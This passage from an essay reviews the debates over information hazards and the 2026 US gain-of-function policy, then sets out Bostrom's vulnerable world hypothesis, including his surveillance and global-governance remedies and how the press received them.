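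Critics said the ban was too vague. The policy prohibits the dangerous category outright but also tells readers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that ending whole categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

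The suspensions of 2025 support the complaint about breadth. About half of the 40 halted projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Those projects were to stay suspended until agencies had issued detailed guidance, due by mid-November under the policy, and set up the new reviews.

The ban also has large gaps. It does not cover purely computational work, such as designing an organism on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. It also does not bind a private laboratory that never seeks federal money, and changing that would take further legislation. In August 2026 NIH separately proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines that followed Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from altered DNA to all biological hazards.

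### Warnings that spread the danger

Among the harms that might justify a ban, the 2026 policy includes an "information hazard". The term comes from Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, where it means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, and three of them bear on the flu disputes:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a deadly virus.
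- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many published facts are the most dangerous.

Removing the methods from the bird flu papers would have kept only the instructions secret. The teams had already announced that the virus could spread between mammals, and months of public argument had drawn attention to the experiment's importance.

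Joy and Kurzweil created an attention hazard themselves by telling newspaper readers that a public file contained a weapon. *Freedom* (2005), a post on the blog Between Hope and Fear, reprinted the warning the day their article appeared because it was "important". Attackers do notice such warnings. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

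Anyone who wants colleagues to keep quiet therefore faces a dilemma, which Bostrom illustrates with Szilard. Few physicists would have a reason to stop publishing unless Szilard explained the danger, but explaining it would spread the knowledge he wanted to contain.

A government has the same problem on a larger scale. It would struggle to defend a ban on basic research without revealing the reason for it, and the excluded scientists would try to work out what the secret was. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

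The dilemma is worst when only one person has made the discovery, and less severe when the danger is obvious to experts. Fouchier and Kawaoka already knew what a bird flu pandemic would do, so critics could argue with them without teaching them anything new.

Bostrom thought it was often best to do nothing about an information hazard rather than impose secrecy, because ignorance has dangers of its own. He also repeated the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people who control secrets have a personal interest in keeping them. But scholars are biased too, since they tend to think their own field deserves support. If society did decide to discourage some kinds of knowledge, Bostrom wanted less prejudiced outsiders to help choose which. Senator Kennedy had made the same complaint about Asilomar, and Bostrom turned it into a general reason not to leave the choice to specialists.

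### One laboratory out of fifty

Even unbiased scientists may fail to keep a secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explained why with a simple model. Suppose several laboratories have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory wants what is best for everyone, but has some chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish.

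If each of *N* laboratories independently publishes with probability *p*, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one publishes is 40 per cent for ten laboratories and 92 per cent for fifty.

| Chance that each laboratory publishes | 3 laboratories | 10 laboratories | 50 laboratories |
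|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |

This is the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. This happens in the model even though nobody is greedy or careless. Real scientists also compete for credit, which raises *p* and makes the problem worse.

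The figures depend on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. In practice, scientists read the same journals and hear the same warnings, so they are often right or wrong together. If the fifty laboratories belonged to five groups, and all the laboratories in a group always made the same decision, the chance of publication would fall from 92 to 23 per cent. If all fifty always agreed, it would be 5 per cent.

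The curse is also stronger when the harm is less clear, because people are more likely to misjudge an act whose harms only slightly outweigh its benefits than one that is plainly catastrophic. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for sport and "a touch of home". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, but one person's decision was enough to cause the damage.

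### Deferring to the group

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. They can first share their evidence, or discount their own enthusiasm as a prudent bidder lowers a bid. If they still disagree, they can leave the decision to a vote, a law or an institution, an approach with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

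In the model, voting greatly reduces the risk of wrongful publication. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that a majority will do so is only about 1 in 360,000. The three philosophers cite the Asilomar pause as a case of scientists deferring to a joint decision. They also mention a 2003 agreement among journals to screen papers that terrorists might misuse. A third journal accepted the horsepox paper after two had refused it, which shows how little one journal's refusal achieves when others remain free to publish.

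The drawback of conformity is that the group may be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if people had always followed the principle of conformity, the world might have lost many valuable acts by dissidents and inventors. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission.

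"The Unilateralist's Curse" answers the historical objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures. It also suggests that scientists used to be too deferential, so the curse partly corrected that fault, whereas science now rewards originality. The objection is convincing for leaks and unpopular theories, whose damage society can usually repair. It is much weaker for a germ that could spread around the world, because a long record of useful dissent would not compensate for one pandemic.

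Who gets a vote also matters. If only the laboratories able to do an experiment take part, the voters will all have chosen to acquire that ability, and those who thought it a bad idea will have excluded themselves. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect, but leave the question open.

The curse can also work in reverse. When any one of several people can block a project, the most pessimistic of them decides, and too many good projects are blocked. The American review system has this weakness. If the researcher, the institution, the national board and the funding agency each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a useful study, about a third of useful studies would be stopped.

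### What self-restraint can still do

Scientists who defend openness point out that secrecy slows down work on defences. Drug developers and public health laboratories far outnumber attackers and may need the same information. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists could check samples for mutations that earlier research had linked to infection in mammals. Lipsitch has argued that safer experiments could provide much of this knowledge, so its usefulness does not justify every method of getting it.

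The public record also makes self-restraint look less effective than it is, since a scientist who keeps a dangerous result secret usually leaves no trace. Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, which is partly why the story is known. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others had the same realisation and also resolved to keep it secret.

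Scientists occasionally announce that they are withholding information. In 2013 Californian researchers described what they believed was a new botulinum toxin with no antidote, but kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. Later tests showed that an existing antidote worked. The secrecy did little obvious harm and might have prevented a disaster, but it made it harder for other laboratories to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

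Professional norms work best when only a few people have the necessary skill. In the model, if three laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of disclosing a secret, there is an 86 per cent chance that it stays secret, and in practice the laboratories can also talk to one another. The bird flu pause lasted a year under such conditions. As equipment becomes cheaper and training spreads, more people can do the work, and fewer of them belong to a group whose members fear each other's disapproval.

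A national law can bind laboratories that would ignore a colleague's appeal, but it leaves other countries free to decide for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues note that the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse also applies to governments. The American policy of 2026 encourages the whole world to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, but it enforces this abroad mainly by withholding American money.

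## The vulnerable world hypothesis, 2018–2019

National rules that differ from country to country would offer little protection if one attack or accident anywhere could kill a large part of humanity, because dangerous research banned in one country could continue in another. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, discusses what the world would need instead. Bostrom circulated a draft in 2018 and published the final version in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019.

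### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. Since nobody can return a ball to the urn, he writes, "our strategy is to hope that there is no black ball".

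Societies have suffered from other people's inventions. European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom knows of no civilization that destroyed itself with its own inventions, although he mentions the Easter Islanders, who cut down their forests, as a possible local case. The record is only mildly reassuring, because earlier inventors had far less power to do harm.

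To illustrate a black ball, he rewrites the history of nuclear weapons. In his version, which he calls "easy nukes", anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard discovers this first and realises that others soon will. A government that believed him could try two things:

- It could ban the knowledge by closing every university physics department. But some of the expelled students would work out the secret, and spies and foreign scientists would spread it too.
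- It could ban the materials. No civilization can do without metal. Police could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass lies everywhere.

After a few cities had blown up, the public would probably accept harsher measures, such as paid informants, constant monitoring and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. People would abandon the cities and live without electricity. Bostrom calls this "the optimistic scenario". In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. The knowledge survives, as it does in *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, and people could use it again once they relearned how to make glass.

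Treaties have helped limit real nuclear weapons to nine states, but those treaties depend on the bomb's ingredients being scarce. No government arranged that scarcity, and Szilard could not have known about it when he first thought of a chain reaction in 1933.

### The hypothesis and the "default condition"

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom also gives a precise version. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

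1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
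3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

The present world has all three. Every government forbids murder, for example, yet murders still happen. Bostrom argues that people can live with this degree of disorder only while a murderer's means are limited.

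The hypothesis holds that devastation would be extremely likely, not certain, so civilization could still survive by luck. It also sets no date. Someone could accept it and expect no black ball for a thousand years, so no period of safety, however long, could refute it. It does not imply that civilization is doomed, because people might change the default condition in time.

The danger might also pass. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people discover the destructive technology and closes when they can afford an adequate defence or lose the ability to use it. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent. He calls the world "stabilized" if the vulnerability remains but the world has changed enough to prevent a catastrophe.

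### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom describes four ways a technology could devastate civilization, of which easy nukes is one. They differ mainly in who does the damage and why.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | They want destruction and can easily get the means |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | They have strong incentives to use a hugely destructive power |
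| 2b | Worse global warming | Great numbers of ordinary people and companies | Each gains from an act that does a little harm |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people taking normal care | They do not know about the danger |

Type 1 depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, terrorism would become a much worse problem, but most cities might survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years if the same five people could instead make a germ that would kill billions after a single release.

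A weapon that destroys only one city at a time could still devastate civilization if it were easy enough to make. Hundreds of people would have to use it, but they would not need to cooperate. Bostrom argues that in any large population a few people will do almost anything, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He expects more people to try after the first attack shows what is possible.

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, which requires no such people, submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area than in reality. The side that attacked first might then escape almost unharmed. In the real world, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect some of their nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find.

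Some invented numbers show how this changes a government's choice. Suppose it rates the harm from a surprise attack at 100 and the harm from attacking first at 10. If it waits, its expected harm is 100 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that its rival will attack, so attacking looks better once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation, and each government's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. If both sides can retaliate, the harm from attacking first is also 100, so attacking is never better than waiting.

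The real Cold War may have been closer to this than most people believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said the Americans could at one time identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. Scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk of nuclear war had always been very low.

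Bostrom also gives a possible example from artificial intelligence. Developers racing to build a superintelligence might have to choose between launching it before it is safe and losing to a rival willing to take more risk, so a developer could go ahead despite seeing the danger clearly.

In "worse global warming", no single government or person could cause the disaster. Many forecasts put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C if governments do little to cut emissions. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the same emissions would cause 15 or 20°C of warming. He concedes that, because carbon dioxide levels were once about ten times higher than today's, complex life could probably not have evolved on such a planet. A more plausible version would involve an industrial chemical that is rare in nature, very useful and harmful only after a long delay.

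### Castle Bravo and hidden danger

The remaining kind of vulnerability is an accident that careful people fail to foresee. Bostrom explains it by comparing two calculations by American weapons scientists. In the 1940s they correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they were wrong about Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954.

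They calculated that the explosion would be 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. It was 15 megatons, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which made up most of the fuel. This produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

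*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the risks of particle accelerators, adds that the same mistake caused a second bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, to release 11 megatons, about three times its predicted yield. The lithium explanation may be incomplete, since the American government was still keeping the exact reasons for the error secret sixty years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

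Fallout spread over some 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Kunkle and Ristvet's *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history for an American defence agency, reports that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area also fell ill, and one of them died.

The designers' margin of error covered only the reactions they had included, so it did not account for the one they had left out. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made this mistake about Castle Bravo and not about whether the atmosphere could ignite. If the atmosphere had been flammable for a reason as easy to miss as the lithium-7 reaction, the first atomic test in 1945 would have ended life on Earth.

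Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 paper, which Bostrom cites, that when experts calculate that a risk is tiny, the chance that their calculation is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose that physicists put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that their reasoning is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

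Bostrom adds that in a true Type 0 case, people would go ahead even without rivals, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The atmosphere case might not meet this condition. Suppose the scientists of 1945 had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the air and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. That would be a failure of cooperation, like the safe first strike.

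Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into strange matter, a remote possibility that Rees had already discussed. Bostrom thinks the chance is negligible if the physicists' analysis is right, and that a hidden flaw in the analysis is far more likely than extraordinary bad luck.

### Why giving up technology is not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world:

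1. restrict technological development;
2. change people's motives;
3. create extremely effective preventive policing;
4. create effective global governance.

The remedies follow from the hypothesis. Restricting technological development would keep it from simply continuing, and each of the other remedies would remove one of the three features of the default condition.

Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", because he thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. This is a strong argument against a total halt, but hardly anyone except Kaczynski had asked for one, and Joy wanted to limit only parts of three fields.

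Bostrom supports limited restraint. He would avoid work on biological weapons and on cheaper uranium enrichment, and he doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as houseplants that glow in the dark, are worth giving more people dangerous skills. He also recommends his older principle of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

Scientists often justify risky work by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work makes no difference to when a discovery happens, it wastes time and money and should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, stopping would delay the discovery, and even a month could matter if a defence were almost ready.

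To fit this kind of choice into the urn metaphor, Bostrom suggests giving the balls different textures that hint at their colour. He also imagines elastic bands between them, so that pulling out one invention drags others along, and he replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations".

Limited restraint has two weaknesses as a complete solution. People can avoid a dangerous line of research only if they recognise it in time, and delaying a weapon does not help for long if an adequate defence is impossible or much harder to develop than the weapon. These weaknesses are Bostrom's main reason for looking beyond relinquishment, and they apply to Joy's proposal as much as to milder ones.

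### Why halving the number of attackers barely helps

Another option would be to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate is low because people know so little about what a future weapon would be like.

Civilizational devastation, as he defines it, can mean the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion. The number of attackers needed to kill that many depends on the weapon:

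| Deaths caused by each attacker | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1,200 |
| 10 million | About 120 |
| 100 million | About 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructiveness as roughly equally likely, so the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from one to about a thousand. If a thousand people are willing to attack and a campaign reduces them to 500, the campaign would save civilization only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000.

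Halving the number of attackers covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301), or 10 per cent of the possibilities in a range of three orders of magnitude. If weaker weapons are also possible, so that as many as a million attackers could be needed, the range is six orders of magnitude and halving that million covers only 5 per cent of it.

The conclusion depends on there being many willing attackers. If there were only ten, and the number needed lay between one and a thousand, halving them would reduce the risk by almost a third, from 33 to 23 per cent. But Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, and halving that number would often make no difference.

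Better motives would help more against a safe first strike than against a problem like global warming, because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom notes that nobody would worry much about a first strike if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But he suspects that half the world's population would do something slightly harmful to save even 1 per cent of their income. If people became altruistic enough to refuse unless they saved 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only when the harmful act saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

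He finds similar gaps in more familiar precautions. Guarding dangerous materials works for uranium but not for glass. The threat of punishment cannot deter someone who is willing to die. More careful risk assessment might prevent a Type 0 accident, but only if no one less careful then ran the experiment.

### The High-tech Panopticon

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Against easy nukes, police would have to stop almost every attacker in advance. If 8,000 people each made one attempt to destroy a city, and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would succeed. If police stopped 99.99 per cent, they would miss fewer than one on average. Even that would not be enough if a single attempt could kill billions, because the chance of stopping all 8,000 would be only about 45 per cent.

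Bostrom describes a system that might come close to the necessary reliability. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. It would work like this:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own.
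2. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to central computers, where AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby.
3. If a program detects something suspicious, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station".
4. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police.

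The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation required them. Other people and programs would watch the officers for signs of abuse. Encryption would not protect a plotter, since the cameras could see whatever he typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments might use such a system.

He also considers cruder measures. He thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people. One advantage of the tags is that they could replace some of this imprisonment.

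### What universal surveillance would cost

Bostrom writes that if the system cost around $140 a year per person, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output both at market exchange rates and at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. These figures and the population figures in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* give the following costs.

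| Year | Total cost | Share of GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.08 trillion | 1.24% | 0.81% |
| 2025 | $1.15 trillion | 0.97% | 0.55% |

Bostrom's claim was therefore correct for 2018 only at purchasing-power parity. By 2025 it was also correct at market exchange rates, partly because inflation had reduced what $140 could buy. Market rates seem more suitable for cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity makes more sense for the officers' wages.

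The more serious problem is that $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate. For every thousand people, it would provide $140,000 a year to cover a thousand devices, their data and the people who respond to alarms. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes four or five full-time employees. In a rich country, their wages could use up the whole sum, so the price is realistic only if software does nearly all the monitoring.

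The cost would also be a much larger share of income in poor countries than the average. Where income is $1,000 a head, $140 is 14 per cent. The system would fail if poor countries could not afford to join, so rich countries would presumably have to pay for them. Bostrom expects savings to offset the cost, because near-total surveillance could almost eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But governments would see those savings only if the system worked and they did not create new offences for it to detect.

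### An authority that could overrule states

Surveillance within countries does little to prevent a safe first strike, because the attackers are governments. Bostrom observes that such surveillance may even make war worse. The bloodiest wars have been between modern states, whose control over their populations allowed them to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

He therefore thinks the world would also need an institution that could compel states to cooperate when the stakes were high enough. It could forbid every state to use a black-ball technology. In the nuclear case, it might order complete disarmament and inspect for cheating, or keep its own arsenal to deter anyone who tried to rearm. It could also force every country to cut emissions to counter dangerous warming.

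The same institution would have to deal with countries that refused to watch their own citizens. If one person with a germ could kill billions, the rest of the world could not tolerate a single gap in surveillance. A country might refuse because its constitution guarantees privacy, but Bostrom compares such a country, even if it was otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. On this view, people could not escape the Panopticon by voting against it or moving abroad.

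Bostrom concludes that policing and global governance together would be enough to stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities. The "surprising strangelets" scenario seems to be an exception, since even perfectly cooperative governments would approve the experiment, not knowing it was dangerous. A world authority would at least remove the pressure to hurry, but a single mistake by that authority could affect everyone.

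### From limiting inventors to watching everyone

Joy wanted scientists to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Bostrom would instead control what people do with knowledge, which he says would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development". Most researchers could therefore carry on, but everyone would be watched, whereas under Joy's plan most people would have noticed only that certain products never appeared.

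The great advantage of his approach is that nobody has to predict which invention will be dangerous. Joy never managed to specify what scientists should give up, and critics such as Dertouzos thought nobody could. A general system for stopping destructive acts could protect people from a technology that nobody had imagined when the system was built. But it would still need to recognise dangerous behaviour, and the police might not know what a new kind of attack looks like until somebody has carried one out.

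Rees had already argued that many more people would gain the power to cause a catastrophe, and he too was willing to accept more surveillance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* cites neither Rees nor Joy, although Bostrom does cite Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and thanks Drexler and John Leslie for comments. A reader who starts with the 2019 paper could easily miss how old its concern about small groups is.

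### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to take such extreme measures if they waited until a black ball appeared. He points to nuclear weapons, which both superpowers recognised as a danger throughout the Cold War. They could have greatly reduced that danger, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by dismantling most of their weapons. But after decades of negotiations, they achieved only limited disarmament.

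A worse danger might produce more determination to act, but it might also be harder to control. States have to agree that there is a problem, negotiate terms, overcome opposition at home and set up institutions. Some people may deny the danger, and governments may be unable to explain it without spreading dangerous information.

Governments could have even less warning that they need surveillance. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a popular blogger then explaining how anybody could use it to commit mass murder. Governments might have only hours or days to act, but a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build.

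Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and keep most of its powers switched off. He acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future ruler could simply switch them on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be "difficult to dismantle" even if officials used it scrupulously for years.

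Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. He adds that a careful project in a calm period might prevent a frightened government from building something worse during a crisis.

The first reply conflicts with the reason for building the system early. If the warning lasts only hours, requiring many bodies to agree could cause a fatal delay, but letting one official act alone would remove the protection. No one could be confident that a dormant system would catch nearly every attacker either, because testing it properly would mean using it on real people. The second reply is more persuasive, since governments do tend to expand surveillance after attacks. But it depends on a well-designed system satisfying a frightened government, which might instead use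 that system as a better starting point for expanding surveillance.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for powers such as the Panopticon or a world government outweigh the arguments against them. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he thinks these are already well known.

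Bostrom argues that if the world is vulnerable, it will need much stronger policing and global governance to gain a general ability to protect itself. This gives people a reason to favour those powers, and he says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance therefore has about five times as much reason to favour them as someone who gives it 10 per cent. Either person could still decide that the danger of tyranny is greater.

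Bostrom briefly lists several drawbacks of surveillance and global governance. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and people who knew that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government might also turn bad with no rival states to correct it, as he had warned in his paper on singletons. But effective global governance could also prevent ordinary wars and increase trade.

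Bostrom also acknowledges that his argument does not require the new powers to be democratic. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. He does not say that this would be desirable, but the argument alone does little to rule out an oppressive solution.

Bostrom's 2019 definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover completely, while a permanent world tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe. People who accept his 2013 argument for giving priority to existential risks should therefore be reluctant to run even a modest risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a temporary disaster. That risk is easier to justify if a black ball could cause extinction. Bostrom names a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes,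 but most of the paper concerns the weaker one.

His immediate suggestions are much less drastic. Governments could start with biotechnology, where he thinks a black ball is most likely. They could track important equipment, require suppliers to check their customers, protect whistleblowers, and ask funding bodies to consider whether a study would help future terrorists. None of these measures requires universal surveillance or a world authority, so people can support them without deciding whether the hypothesis is true.

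## How the vulnerable world hypothesis was received

Most people who heard of Bostrom's hypothesis heard of it before *Global Policy* published the final paper. The draft was online by November 2018, when the economist Robin Hanson criticised it on his blog and the journalist Kelsey Piper explained it to readers of the news site Vox. Bostrom had left open whether the hypothesis was true, but Vox gave Piper's article a less cautious headline, *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (2018).

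One reader of the draft warned in an online discussion that journalists would mistake the High-tech Panopticon for a policy recommendation, especially because Bostrom had estimated its cost and listed its benefits. The reader suggested making the passage more boring.

### The necklace in the headlines

On 17 April 2019 Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, interviewed Bostrom about the paper on stage in Vancouver. TED released the recording that December as *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019). Bostrom showed a picture of the necklace with cameras and joked that people might accept it more easily if someone called it a "freedom tag". A few minutes later he stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance.

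The day before the interview, The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) summed up Bostrom's four remedies as stopping Google, agreeing on morals, creating a surveillance state and setting up a world government. Despite its tone, the article said that he was not endorsing the view as correct.

Business Insider's *An Oxford philosopher who's inspired Elon Musk thinks mass surveillance might be* (2019) quoted Bostrom's warning about the risks, but added that he still thought the ends might justify the means. As support, it quoted him saying that people seem "doomed anyway" as individuals. The transcript shows that he was joking about old age while answering a different question, about how likely humanity was to be doomed.

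Business Insider also reported that Bostrom wanted surveillance to stop a dangerous technology from existing. He had told Anderson nearly the opposite: with good enough policing and governance, people could take every ball out of the urn of possible inventions and benefit greatly. The article left out his most practical suggestion, that only four or five places in the world should make DNA to order.

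Futurism quoted the warning at greater length and concluded that Bostrom preferred surveillance to the end of civilization. That conclusion is fair, but he had not said that people already faced this choice. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*.

The reader's prediction was therefore about half right. Several journalists included the qualifications, but the headlines were about surveillance, and the modest proposals got little attention. The image also lasted. Some years later, in *What awaits us?*, an essay comparing Bostrom with the novelist Toni Morrison, Banks wrote that Bostrom "points us toward a highly controlled surveillance world order". She acknowledged that he saw risks but presented "turnkey totalitarianism" as part of his design, when he had used the phrase as a warning.

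Bostrom was partly to blame if readers thought he was recommending mass surveillance. The journal version of his paper opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that a general ability to cope with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He was describing what that ability would require, but a busy reader could easily take the sentence for advice.

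Two years later, Bostrom and his colleague van der Merwe rewrote the argument for the magazine *Aeon*. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021) kept the necklace and explained in brackets that the Orwellian overtones were intentional. They again offered "no judgment" on whether the case for such powers outweighed the case against. They thought a surveillance system might be both highly effective and hard to abuse, but would not say how likely anyone was to achieve this. Their recommended first steps included giving the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance, a power negotiators had failed to agree on in 2001.

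Bostrom's position changed little over these years. He told Anderson that there might well be black balls in the urn, along with "golden balls" that would protect people from them, and called himself a "frightened optimist". In November 2023 he discussed with UnHerd (2023) how governments might exploit AI for surveillance. Oxford closed his institute in April 2024.

### No sign of a trend

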